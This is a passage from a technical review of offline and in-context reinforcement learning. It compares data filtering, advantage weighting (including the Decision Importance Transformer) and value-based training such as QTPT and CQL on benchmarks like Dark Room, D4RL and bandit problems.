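The correction also applies to only one action at a time. $P(g \mid s,a,h)$ is still the probability of $g$ when the behaviour policy chooses every later action. In the deterministic environment of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the behaviour policy chose evenly between two first moves but acted badly after the better one. Both first moves have a weight of 1, so the correction leaves the worse one about 98 times as likely for a target return of 5. In a pooled dataset, an action may likewise look good because skilled demonstrators took it more often and played well afterwards. The weights also don't separate luck from skill when a gamble sometimes produces the requested return.

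Like any reweighting, the correction cannot recover an action that is missing from the recorded data. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) raises the same objection to a method that weights actions by their quality, since that method also trains only on the actions in its contexts. The paper instead proposes searching all states and actions for good training labels, which requires trying the missing actions in the training environments and estimating their returns.

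## Weighting and filtering the data by quality

Importance weights don't depend on whether an action was good. A more direct correction is to train by ordinary imitation but give more weight to good behaviour. The weights can apply to trajectories, single actions or whole learning histories. The simplest scheme keeps some examples and discards the rest.

### Cloning only the best trajectories

Chen and colleagues tried that scheme in the paper introducing the decision transformer, to test whether their model was merely imitating the best part of its data. They ranked the recorded steps by the return of the episode they came from, kept the top share and trained a plain clone on it. On the medium-replay data for the three D4RL bodies and a simple reaching task, keeping the top 10% raised the clone's average score from 18.6 to 53.7. On the medium data, it lowered the average slightly, from 60.7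 to 59.7. One policy produced all the medium data, so its best episodes differ little from the rest.

Filtering can even extract a good policy from random behaviour. In another of their experiments, an agent had to pick up a key in one room and use it two rooms later. The data were random walks, and a random agent succeeds about 3% of the time. From 10,000 walks, a clone of the successful ones learned to succeed in 95.1% of attempts, while a clone of all of them managed 1.6%. Omori and colleagues found a similar effect in robot-arm data from partly trained agents, where fewer than one recording in five succeeded. Cloning only the successes raised the average success rate on two tasks from 0.45 to 0.89, against 0.86 for the decision transformer. (These figures are the best result from each training run, so they are somewhat optimistic.)

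A clone of the successful episodes is closely related to a model conditioned on success and has the same weakness. The random walker had no preference among actions, so there was little bias to remove. But in the two-action example, half of the 180 successes took the worse action, B. A clone of them therefore earns 0.5, the same as the model conditioned on success.

Discarding data can also make a clone worse. Chen and colleagues' Atari dataset was small, with 500,000 steps per game, and cloning only the top 10% scored much lower than cloning all of it. The score fell from 138.9 to 28.5 in Breakout and from 85.2 to 2.5 in Pong. A network that reads images needs many examples to learn to recognise what it sees, and mediocre play supplies them. The drop was smaller on robot data that were already good. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) compared clones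 of all the recordings with clones of the best 90% on three tasks, and the full data gave slightly better scores on each. On a harder pick-and-place task, keeping only the best half lowered the score from 0.818 to 0.723. The differences on robot data all lie within the spread of the results, so none is strong evidence on its own.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of sample size. If a dataset holds $N$ trajectories and the filter keeps a fraction $\rho$, the cloned policy learns from $\rho N$ of them, and matching the best policy may require a $\rho$ that shrinks exponentially with episode length. A return-conditioned model can also learn from the trajectories the filter would discard, although it may need a larger network because it has to represent behaviour at every return. Omori and colleagues' results give only weak support for the benefit of learning from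 those extra trajectories. Training a decision transformer on the filtered data lowered its D4RL average from 75.4 to 72.9 but raised its success rate on the robot-arm tasks from 0.86 to 0.91.

The user also has to choose the cut-off. Chen and colleagues point out that finding the best one requires running the clones in the real environment, so they did not consider the method realistic for offline training. Nguyen and colleagues avoid a sharp cut-off by keeping every trajectory and sampling the high-return ones more often.

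### From trajectories to single actions

A trajectory's return is a crude measure of how good its individual actions are. In the two-step stitching example, both recordings have a return of 1 and each contains one good action and one bad one, so no filter on returns can separate the good actions from the bad. A policy cloned from both recordings has an average return of 1, out of a possible 2.

Advantages do separate them, at $+0.5$ for the good action and $-0.5$ for the bad one in both states. Suppose the loss weights each recorded action by $\exp(A/\eta)$, where $A$ is the action's advantage and $\eta$ sets how sharply the weights favour good actions. At $\eta = 1$, the clone takes the good action 73% of the time in each state and averages 1.46. At $\eta = 0.1$, it almost always takes the good action and averages nearly 2.

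This method, advantage-weighted regression, is a standard tool for offline training on a single task. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) describes it as selectively copying the good actions in a dataset. Versions differ in how they estimate the advantage. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the original subtracts a learned state value from the return that followed the action, while a later version, AWAC, replaces that return with a learned action value to reduce the variance. The choice strongly affects behaviour-policy bias, as a calculation below shows.

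### The Decision Importance Transformer

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, by Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), extends the weighting to in-context learners. Their Decision Importance Transformer, or DIT, has the architecture of the decision-pretrained transformer but needs no optimal labels. It trains on the recorded actions themselves, with the loss

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A^{\beta}_z(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\log \pi(a \mid s,z)\right]$$

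where $z$ is the task, $A^\beta_z$ is the advantage under the behaviour policy for that task, and the average runs over the tasks, states and actions in the data. For the moment, suppose that the model knows both $z$ and the true advantages.

Dong and colleagues prove that minimising this loss amounts to solving a second problem that is easier to interpret:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[A^{\beta}_z(s,a) - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,z)\,\|\,\beta_z(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

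Here the actions come from the new policy $\pi$. The first term rewards it for choosing actions that beat the behaviour policy's average. The second charges it for departing from the behaviour policy, at a price of $\eta$ per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence. Within one state, this whole expression equals a constant minus $\eta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and

$$\pi^\star(a \mid s,z) = \frac{\beta_z(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A^{\beta}_z(s,a)/\eta\big)}{Z_z(s)}$$

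where $Z_z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The divergence is lowest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^\star$, so $\pi^\star$ is the solution.

The training loss leaves out $Z_z(s)$. Dong and colleagues justify this by showing that it is close to 1 when the advantages are small compared with $\eta$. That assumption is restrictive, since the weights are then also close to 1 and hardly change the clone. It is also unnecessary if the model is flexible enough, because $Z_z(s)$ is the same for every action in a state. Omitting it changes only how heavily the loss weights each state, which matters when the model is too limited to fit every state well.

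The behaviour policy is still a factor in $\pi^\star$. For two actions, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^\star(\text{A})}{\pi^\star(\text{B})} = \frac{\beta(\text{A})}{\beta(\text{B})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(\text{A})-Q(\text{B})}{\eta}\right)$$

In the two-action example, the values are 0.9 and 0.1, so the second factor is $\exp(0.8/\eta)$.

| $\eta$ | Share of A when it is 10% of the record | Average reward in that case | Share of A when it is 1% of the record |
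|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

At $\eta = 1$, weighting removes less of the bias than conditioning on success, which gave A a share of 0.5. At $\eta = 0.1$, weighting removes almost all of the bias. Conditioning on success cannot be adjusted this way, because its correction depends only on the ratio of the two success rates. The right $\eta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\eta$ by ten.

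Dong and colleagues recommend a large $\eta$ for a good behaviour policy and a small one for a poor policy, but they used $\eta = 1$ in all their experiments. They also discounted future rewards by $\gamma = 0.8$ per step, so even a robot that walked straight to a goal ten cells away and stayed there would have a return of only about 0.67. The weights of any two actions at that distance therefore differ by at most a factor of two, so the ideal policy there stays fairly close to the clone.

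### When the weighted policy beats its data

Dong and colleagues also bound the improvement in expected discounted return, $G$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G(\pi^\star)-G(\beta)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[C^D\big] \;-\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[C^A\sqrt{C^D/2}\Big]$$

For each task, $C^D$ is the average divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy. $C^A$ is the size of the new policy's average advantage in the state where that average is largest.

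The behaviour policy scores exactly zero on the objective above, because its average advantage and divergence are both zero. The policy that maximises the objective must therefore have an average advantage of at least $\eta$ times its divergence, which gives the positive term. The negative term is needed because the advantages are averaged over states the behaviour policy visits, and the new policy may visit others.

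The bound guarantees an improvement only when the advantages are small. As they shrink, the positive term falls with their square and the negative term with their cube, so the positive term eventually outweighs the negative one. If the advantages have the same spread in every state and $\gamma = 0.8$, their standard deviation must be below roughly an eighth of $\eta$ for the guarantee to hold. For a single decision, $\gamma$ is effectively zero, so the negative term disappears.

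This condition is stricter than it needs to be. The average advantage of $\pi^\star$ is non-negative in every state, so by the policy improvement theorem it is never worse than the policy it improves on. A trained network may not come close to $\pi^\star$, however, since it has to infer the task and estimate the advantages.

### Estimating advantages when the tasks have no labels

Dong and colleagues consider datasets in which trajectories are not labelled by task and each task may have only a few trajectories. An action that is good for one goal may be bad for another, so a single value function for the whole dataset would be useless. The trajectories also cannot be grouped by task to fit a separate value function for each task.

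They therefore train two more transformers, which infer the task from context. One estimates the action value $Q$ and the other the state value $V$, and subtracting $V$ from $Q$ gives the estimated advantage. For step $h$ of a trajectory, the $V$ network receives the current state, along with the earlier states and the discounted return that followed each. The $Q$ network also receives the actions. Both learn to predict the return that followed step $h$, and a second term in the loss penalises estimates at neighbouring steps that are inconsistent with the Bellman equation. Because the networks train on all the trajectories together, data from one task can improve the estimates for similar tasks.

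As written, this design can let a network predict the return without evaluating the action. The return from one step equals that step's reward plus 0.8 times the return from the next, so when the reward is zero, as it usually is in the dark room, a network could calculate its target by dividing the previous return by 0.8. Both networks would then predict the actual return, and the estimated advantage would be close to zero. DIT's gains over unweighted training suggest that the networks did not rely fully on this shortcut.

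The policy transformer trains last, using the estimated weights and a context from the same task. Performance dropped sharply when Dong and colleagues supplied a context from a different task.

### What DIT achieved

The bandit problems are the cleanest test because the data was not deliberately biased towards good arms. Each problem had 20 arms whose average rewards depended on ten shared features. Each behaviour policy mixed a random distribution over the arms with a preference for one arm picked at random, so the most frequent arm was no more likely than any other to be good. On new problems, DIT found good arms quickly and kept its regret low over 200 pulls, doing at least as well as UCB and Thompson sampling. Given a dataset from a random policy, it chose clearly better arms than Thompson sampling and was only slightly worse than the decision-pretrained transformer, which had optimal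 labels. The comparison with the classical algorithms slightly favours DIT, because the versions used estimated each arm separately, while a trained transformer can learn how the arms' rewards are related.

For the dark room, Dong and colleagues used 80 goals for training and 20 for testing. To mix optimal actions into the data, they used a behaviour policy that took the optimal action with probability $p$ at each step and a random one otherwise. They kept $p$ low enough that the average reward stayed below 30% of the optimum. On the test goals, DIT began with lower returns than both algorithm distillation and the decision-pretrained transformer, then overtook them and was still improving as it approached the fortieth episode. The same model without the weights performed poorly. When given pre-collected random or expert trajectories as context, DIT was competitive with the decision-pretrained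 transformer.

The weights clearly helped, but the mistakes in the dark-room data were random, and random mistakes are the easiest kind to correct. The optimal action was the most common one in every state for any $p$ above zero, so a clone that knew the goal could have acted optimally by always taking its most probable action. The experiments instead sampled actions from both models. The left-biased robot would be a much harder test because its most common move is wrong.

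In Miniworld, the agent sees a small colour image of a three-dimensional room and must reach one of four coloured boxes. The data had the same mixture of optimal and random actions, and DIT again did much better than the unweighted version. Dong and colleagues also trained a decision-pretrained transformer with optimal labels for the states in the data, which they intended as an upper limit on what weighting could achieve. But when the models had to collect their own experience, this transformer struggled while DIT gradually improved. It was therefore not a true upper limit, and optimal labels evidently do not guarantee good exploration.

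The two control tasks were a robot hand reaching for hidden targets and a simulated cheetah running at unknown speeds, with five test tasks in each. The data came from the training runs of SAC agents that eventually learned the tasks well, so it again included good actions. DIT beat the unweighted version and a prompted decision transformer in every test. It also beat algorithm distillation, which had complete learning histories. However, those histories came from SAC, and in Son and colleagues' experiments SAC histories were poor data to imitate. The decision-pretrained transformer still did better than DIT, especially with the robot hand. Dong and colleagues attribute this to its optimal labels for states outside the recorded trajectories.

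They acknowledge that DIT needs behaviour policies with reasonable rewards and is very unlikely to find near-optimal actions from purely random trajectories. (Methods that train on action values have attempted that.)

### Filtering whole learning histories

Weighting by quality needs more care in algorithm distillation, because the poor early episodes show the model how a learner improves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore judge each history as a whole. They give it one score for improvement and another for stability:

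$$\text{Improvement} = \frac{\bar R + (R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}})}{2R_{\max}}, \qquad \text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{\bar D}{R_{\max}}$$

$\bar R$ is the average return of the episodes in the history, and $R_{\text{high}}$ and $R_{\text{low}}$ are the best and worst returns among them. $R_{\max}$ is the highest return available in that environment. $\bar D$ is the average drop in return from one episode to the next, counting only the episodes where the return fell. The total score is $U = \text{Improvement} + \lambda \cdot \text{Stability}$, with $\lambda = 1$ in the main experiments.

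The program then compares the histories from one environment and keeps each with probability

$$p = \frac{U - U_{\min}}{U_{\max} - U_{\min}}$$

It goes through the histories repeatedly until the new dataset is as large as the old one, so the best histories appear several times and the worst one never appears. The table shows the rule applied to four invented histories in an environment where the best possible return is 10.

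| History | Improvement | Stability | Chance of keeping it on each pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 10 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns 10 in every episode | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ranges from 0 to 10 and averages 5, with an average drop of 4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| Returns 0 in every episode | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule ranks steady learning above constant expertise, as algorithm distillation requires. A history in which the agent never achieves anything still gets the highest stability score, which helps explain why Chen and colleagues found that very large values of $\lambda$ worked less well than moderate ones. Ignoring stability altogether also worked less well.

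They collected 100 PPO histories in each environment and trained three kinds of model with and without the filter: algorithm distillation, the planning method of Son and colleagues, and the decision-pretrained transformer. They then repeated the experiment with noisy data, in which 30% of the histories came from agents that acted at random. The table shows the percentage gain in average test return from filtering.

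| Task | Distillation | Distillation, noisy data | Planning | Planning, noisy data | Optimal labels | Optimal labels, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 25.1 | 90.7 | 15.2 | 19.0 | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Dark Room with shuffled controls | 5.0 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Larger Dark Room | 3.2 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 17.3 | 26.1 | 13.9 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 10.1 |
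| Average | 8.8 | 27.8 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 12.4 |

Filtering helped in every case, though often by only a few per cent, and each result comes from three training runs. The large average gain for distillation on noisy data comes mostly from one task, the ordinary Dark Room. Without it, the gain is about 7%, compared with 3% on clean data. The models in the last two columns learn from optimal labels instead of imitating the recorded actions, so filtering must help them by supplying better contexts or more useful states to train on.

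Chen and colleagues also trained the models on only the first half of every history, which left out the later stages of learning. Filtering still gave average gains of 5% to 11%. On eight robot-arm tasks, the average gain was 11.7% for distillation and 46.2% for planning, with individual results ranging from a loss of 0.8% to a gain of 141.3%. When SAC histories replaced PPO histories, the average gain for distillation was 44% across four tasks, with one result above 100%. A large percentage gain may partly reflect a low starting point.

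All the PPO histories in one environment come from the same algorithm, so the filter mostly selects lucky runs. Some of them probably did well because their early random moves led towards the goal. A model trained on those runs may learn to treat early moves as a clue to the goal's position, as in the two-box problem, although any such harm was probably small, given the gains. The scores are also relative to the other histories, so the filter would keep the best runs even if PPO had learned badly in all 100.

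### Bad actions, wrong estimates and missing actions

Any finite positive weight leaves some probability on a recorded bad action. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a policy trained with such weights is therefore strictly worse than the best policy whenever the data contain suboptimal actions. The difference may be tiny. In the two-action example, $\eta = 0.1$ leaves only 0.3% of the probability on B. The difference disappears if the model takes its most probable action and the weights have made that the right one, which in the example requires an $\eta$ below 0.36. Discarding every action with a negative advantage also removes the difference, but only if the advantages are correct.

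Errors in the advantage estimate are a more serious problem. An error of $\delta$ multiplies an action's weight by $\exp(\delta/\eta)$. If the estimate is too high by 0.5, the weight is multiplied by 1.6 at $\eta = 1$ and by 148 at $\eta = 0.1$. The low $\eta$ that removes the bias therefore also makes the method very sensitive to these errors.

Some advantage estimates are systematically wrong, such as those that use the reward each attempt received instead of the action's average reward. At $\eta = 0.1$, these estimates give almost all the weight in the two-action example to the 180 successes, half of which took B. The share of A is then 0.50, compared with 0.997 for the true advantages, so the method again amounts to conditioning on success. In the choice between a certain 0.9 and a gamble that pays 1 a tenth of the time, lowering $\eta$ shifts weight towards the gamble, which is worse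 on average. If the behaviour policy chooses evenly, the safe action's share falls from 0.79 at $\eta = 0.1$ to 0.06 at $\eta = 0.02$, because the few winning gambles receive enormous weights. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes a related fault in the common shortcut of estimating the advantage as the value of the next state minus that of the current one. In a random environment, this credits the action with whatever happened next.

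Even perfect advantages can favour the worse action, because they assume that the behaviour policy will choose all later actions. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' environment with two first moves, the behaviour policy plays so badly after the better move that the worse one has the higher value under that policy. Advantage weights would promote the worse move, and a smaller $\eta$ would promote it more strongly. Advantage weighting guarantees that the new policy improves on the behaviour policy, but the new policy can still be far worse than the best one.

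Weighting also changes only the effective frequency of recorded actions, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) points out, so it cannot promote an action missing from the data. For continuous actions, a network may blend neighbouring examples, but its training targets are still recorded actions. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead searches near each recorded action for one with a higher estimated value and trains the policy to imitate that action.

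*Proximal Action Replacement* tests two changes to TD3+BC, a value-based method with a cloning term. TD3+BC alone averages 75.3 on nine D4RL datasets. Discarding recorded actions that would pull the policy away from higher estimated values raised the average to 78.7. Replacing some recorded actions with ones from the learned policy that looked better raised it to 87.7, but only when replacements whose estimated values were unusual for the state were given less weight. Without this weighting, the average fell to 74.3, slightly below TD3+BC alone.

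## Training on action values instead of recorded actions

Weights and filters change how much each recorded action counts in training, but the model still learns to predict those actions. A model can instead predict the value of every available action and choose the one with the highest predicted value. Moeini and colleagues found in their survey that in-context learners trained on rewards usually gathered their own experience, while those trained on fixed datasets usually imitated actions. Value learning can also use a fixed dataset, and it requires few changes to the transformer.

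### The Q-target update

Lin and colleagues, in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), call their version a Q-target pretrained transformer, or QTPT. Like an in-context imitator, it reads the history $D_{t-1}$ of the present task and the current state $s_t$, but it outputs a predicted value for each action. For each recorded step, the training program computes a target:

$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s_{t+1}, a', D_t)$$

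The loss is the squared difference between this target and the predicted value of the recorded action:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \big(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t,D_{t-1}) - y_t\big)^2$$

The training target is a Bellman backup whose state includes the history. At test time, the model takes the action with the highest predicted value, adds the result to the history and predicts again, without updating its parameters.

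The recorded action now determines which prediction to correct and is no longer the answer to copy. Write $x$ for the history and state together. With unlimited data, the average loss at $x$ is

$$\sum_a \beta(a \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x,a)-y)^2 \mid x,a\big]$$

Each action has its own term in the loss, and that term is lowest when $Q(x,a)$ equals the average target after that action. The behaviour policy's frequency $\beta(a \mid x)$ weights the term but does not change the value of $Q(x,a)$ that minimises it. If the network can fit each value separately, choosing an action more often therefore makes its estimated value more precise but not higher.

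In the two-action example, given enough data, A's value is 0.9 and B's is 0.1 whether A makes up 10% of the record or 1%. The model always takes A and earns 0.9. Values also average over luck, so the gamble that pays 1 a tenth of the time is worth 0.1 and the safe action is worth 0.9. Lin and colleagues show that random rewards make the targets noisier but do not change the prediction that minimises the loss for fixed targets.

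The maximum in the target also removes the effect of the behaviour policy's later mistakes. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' environment with two first moves, importance weights and advantage weights both still favoured the worse move, because the behaviour policy played badly after the better one. A backup that uses the maximum values the better move as if the best action always followed it.

Because the history is part of the input, an action's value can also include the benefit of what the agent learns from it. In the tasks where a familiar action gives a reward of 1 half the time and an unfamiliar one gives it either always or never, an agent with two attempts earns 0.5 on average by trying the unfamiliar action first. Its second attempt then earns 1 if the unfamiliar action was rewarded and an average of 0.5 if it was not, for an expected total of 1.25. Starting with the familiar action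 gives an expected total of 1. A model with correct values therefore explores without any added randomness, even if the behaviour policy seldom took the unfamiliar action.

### Actions missing from the data

If the behaviour policy never takes an action at $x$, the loss has no term for that action. The network can only predict its value by generalising from other cases, yet the maximum in the target still includes that prediction. Suppose three untried actions are all worth 0, and the network's prediction for each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The average error is zero, but the highest of the three predictions is 0.75 on average. The backup then passes this overestimate to the previous step. An agent that gathers its own data would eventually try the action and discover the mistake, but an agent trained offline cannot try it.

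Lin and colleagues measured this in a bandit problem with ten arms, where the behaviour policy used only seven arms in each task. They gave the model 199 pulls of those seven arms and let it choose any of the ten for the last pull. In 20.6% of tasks, it chose an untried arm that was worse than the best tried one. The model did not overvalue the untried arms on average, so these bad choices came from picking the arm with the highest prediction.

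QTPT already included two partial remedies. It took the values in the target from a separate copy of the network that was updated only occasionally, and it replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favoured high values. Without these remedies, the rate of harmful choices rose to 25.9%.

A stronger remedy is conservative training, as in CQL, which adds this penalty to the loss:

$$\alpha\Big[\log \sum_a \exp Q(x,a) - Q(x,a_t)\Big]$$

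The penalty shrinks when the recorded action's value rises relative to the values of other actions. No term offsets the penalty for an action missing from the data, so training lowers that action's value.

But this penalty is also a cloning loss, because the expression in brackets is the negative log-probability of the recorded action if action probabilities are proportional to $\exp Q(x,a)$. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues describe CQL as a blend of plain value learning and imitation in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025). The penalty can therefore bring back behaviour-policy bias. In the two-action example, A keeps the higher value only if $\alpha$ is below 0.36 when the behaviour policy takes A 10% of the time, or below about 0.03 when it takes A 1% of the time. Above those limits, the model chooses B, the worse and more common action.

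*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, by Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), illustrates the trade-off in offline training without in-context learning. They varied how far the cloning term in TD3+BC let the policy move from the recorded actions. Over nine D4RL datasets, TD3+BC averaged 62.6 under the tightest setting they report and 66.6 across the tighter settings. The average fell to 41.9 at intermediate settings and 19.3 at the loosest, where the policy can exploit errors in the values.

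Training a chain of four policies, each kept close to the one before it, raised the intermediate average to 79.9. The first policy stayed near the data and supplied the actions for the value targets, while the last moved further away and was used in the test. Keeping the later policies close to the first one instead worked about as well on average. The gain may therefore come from computing the targets with a policy near the data and acting with one further from it, although Choi and colleagues did not show that the values became more accurate.

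### Value learning compared with algorithm distillation

Tarasov and colleagues compared value learning with algorithm distillation on more than 150 datasets, using the same transformer design. They tried three methods in the grid worlds. DQN learns values without any safeguard for offline data, and CQL adds the conservative penalty. IQL computes its targets from a state value learned on recorded actions only, so it avoids maximising over untried ones. (In some environments they added the CQL penalty to IQL too.)

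The data came from learners in two sizes of Dark Room and two sizes of Key-to-Door. Tarasov and colleagues used whole learning histories and also divided them into early, middle and final thirds. They scored each model by its returns over 100 episodes on new tasks, as a share of an expert's. Across these datasets, CQL improved on algorithm distillation by 28.8%, IQL by 23.7% and DQN by 16.6%. The averages depend strongly on the quality of the data:

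| Training data | Algorithm distillation | DQN | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Middle third | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Final third | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Whole histories | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Value learning gained most from the early data, where the learners had completed 10% to 32% of episodes. DQN did best there, probably because it lacks the conservative penalty, which pulls a model towards the recorded actions even when they are poor. On the final third, where 81% to 98% of episodes succeeded, that pull helped, and DQN scored below imitation.

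Imitation did better than value-based training in the smallest Dark Rooms. When trained on whole histories from 20 goals, one per goal, algorithm distillation, the imitation method, scored 0.32 and CQL, a value-based method, scored 0.23. With 40 goals, algorithm distillation scored 0.43 and CQL 0.36. Tarasov and colleagues call the lead slight, but it was larger on data from the final third of the histories, where imitation scored highest on all six datasets from the 9 by 9 room. On one of them it scored 0.34, while all three value-based methods scored 0.10.

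They suggest that accurate values are harder to learn than actions when there are so few tasks. The shortage of failures may also matter, because a record in which almost every episode succeeds contains little evidence about what happens after a wrong move. On that dataset, the value-based models scored at most 0.26 even on the goals they had trained on, against 0.62 for imitation, so the problem was not only a failure to generalise.

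In Key-to-Door, value learning needed fewer histories than algorithm distillation. In the smaller version, with one history for each of 250 goals, CQL scored 0.65 and algorithm distillation scored 0.33. With five histories per goal, the scores rose to 0.83 and 0.68.

Value learning also depends less on the order of the episodes, since its target uses only a single step and the history before it. Tarasov and colleagues shuffled the episodes in the larger Dark Room and Key-to-Door, which removed the steady improvement that algorithm distillation copies. The value-based methods then did better on average than algorithm distillation, except for CQL in Dark Room. When they sorted the shuffled episodes by return, CQL and IQL beat the other two methods in Key-to-Door. In Dark Room, DQN and IQL did better with shuffled than sorted data, which Tarasov and colleagues could not explain.

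They also trained models on only 1% of an existing dataset from XLand-MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds whose rules and goals vary between tasks. The value-based methods scored between 0.40 and 0.46, roughly double algorithm distillation's low score of 0.22. In the last test episode, the value-based models earned between 0.39 and 0.45 on average, while the recorded episodes averaged 0.48. This comparison is rough because the test tasks were new, but it provides no evidence that the models surpassed the behaviour in their data.

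The results were less favourable in two other settings. On simulated robots with continuous actions, conservative methods beat algorithm distillation except on the final third of the data, where they were about equal. Plain value learning did worse than imitation on these robots. A continuous action space always contains untried actions, which makes overvaluation more dangerous. In a version of Dark Room with camera images, CQL averaged 0.32 and imitation 0.30.

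Conditioning imitation on a high return did not bring the same benefit. When Tarasov and colleagues added a return-to-go to algorithm distillation and set it to the maximum, its average performance over eight datasets changed from 0.69 to 0.68.

They chose settings and training checkpoints by running the models in the environments, so the comparison was not purely offline. They tried 54 settings for algorithm distillation but only 9 for CQL, so the extra tuning favoured imitation. Their action values also put little weight on rewards that exploration leads to in later episodes. In the 9 by 9 Dark Room they discounted rewards by 0.7 per step, so a reward 20 steps away counted for less than a thousandth of an immediate one.

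### QTPT with random and skilled data

Lin and colleagues tested value learning more directly on data from weak policies. Their imitation baseline had the same architecture as QTPT but learned to predict the recorded actions. In a bandit problem with ten arms and 200 pulls, they mixed random trajectories with ones from LinUCB, an algorithm that estimates how an arm's features affect its reward and favours arms whose estimated reward is high or uncertain. The table shows the total reward lost by not always pulling the best arm, averaged over five training runs.

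| Share of trajectories from LinUCB | QTPT | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0 | 220.9 |
| 50% | 36.2 | 140.0 |
| 100% | 38.1 | 46.3 |

Imitation improved as the share of skilled behaviour rose, whereas QTPT did slightly better with random data. The pattern was the same with small, untrained versions of three common language-model designs, although QTPT's advantage on skilled data was small in two of them.

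Another test shows that random data can teach exploration. The model has ten pulls across five arms, so it must decide quickly when to stop exploring. After training on 1 million random pulls, QTPT closed 85.4% of the gap between random play and the best possible strategy. RL², which collected its own data, closed 58.9% with the same number of training pulls. With 5 million training pulls, both closed about 93%.

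### What the error bound guarantees

Lin and colleagues divide QTPT's shortfall from the best policy into two parts. Sample bias comes from the limited data and the behaviour policy that collected it. Model bias comes from the transformer's inability to represent the ideal values exactly. For $n$ training trajectories of $T$ steps, with $n$ large, the sample bias is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{L}\left[T^2\left(\Big(\frac{2\log(2T/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4} + \Big(\frac{\log|\mathcal{Q}|}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right) + TB\right]$$

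with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\mathcal{Q}|$ is the number of value functions the model could represent, and $B$ bounds the remaining error in the Bellman equation. $L$ is one divided by the smallest positive probability with which the behaviour policy produces a particular history and next action. For tasks with several steps, the model bias is at most $2T\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the transformer's approximation error, plus a term that shrinks with more data.

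The bound depends only on whether the behaviour policy covers what the best policy would do, not on whether the recorded actions were good. The guarantee for supervised pretraining instead bounds the distance to the algorithm that supplied the labels, which may itself be poor.

In practice the bound is far too loose to predict performance. If a behaviour policy picks at random among five actions for 20 steps, each sequence of actions has a probability of about $10^{-14}$, so $L$ is at least $10^{14}$. Offsetting this would take about $10^{28}$ times as many trajectories, and the term with $B$ would remain. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not ensure a small $L$ when there are many possible histories.

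They also give conditions under which QTPT should do at least about as well as imitation. One condition is that the best policy takes each action less than twice as often as the behaviour policy does, so where a single action is best, the behaviour policy must already take it more than half the time. A behaviour policy that chooses at random among five or ten actions does not meet this condition, so the evidence that QTPT helps with weak data comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

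### Context, bootstrapping and the Dark Room claim

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Lin and colleagues removed them one at a time in a 10 by 10 Dark Room with 100-step episodes. These are the average rewards on new goals:

| Version | Trained on random data | Trained on expert data |
|---|---|---|
| QTPT | 14.46 | 18.29 |
| Recorded returns as targets, without bootstrapping | 9.33 | 13.77 |
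| No history in the input | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The history was essential, as expected when the goal is invisible. Bootstrapping (using the model's own value predictions in its targets) also appears to help. Without it, the target is the return that followed in the recording, which includes the effects of any mistakes. The evidence for bootstrapping is weaker because the 95% intervals overlap and reflect variation between test episodes, not between training runs.

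Lin and colleagues say that random data can outperform expert data in Dark Room, but in this table expert data scored higher for the full method, again with overlapping intervals. A later test with a smaller model and five training runs gave 8.3 for random data, 15.8 for an equal mixture and 6.2 for expert data, but the scores for random data and the mixture varied too much between runs for this ranking to be reliable either. The bandit results support the claim well, but the Dark Room results do not.

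The word "expert" is also misleading here. Lin and colleagues describe the Dark Room expert as avoiding walls and staying put once it receives a reward. It can do this without knowing where the goal is, so its data include searching as well as many rewarded steps. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about data from an agent that walks straight to the goal.

QTPT's main failure was in Key-to-Door with only expert data. Each episode contains at most two rewards, and backups must carry information from them through many steps without a reward.

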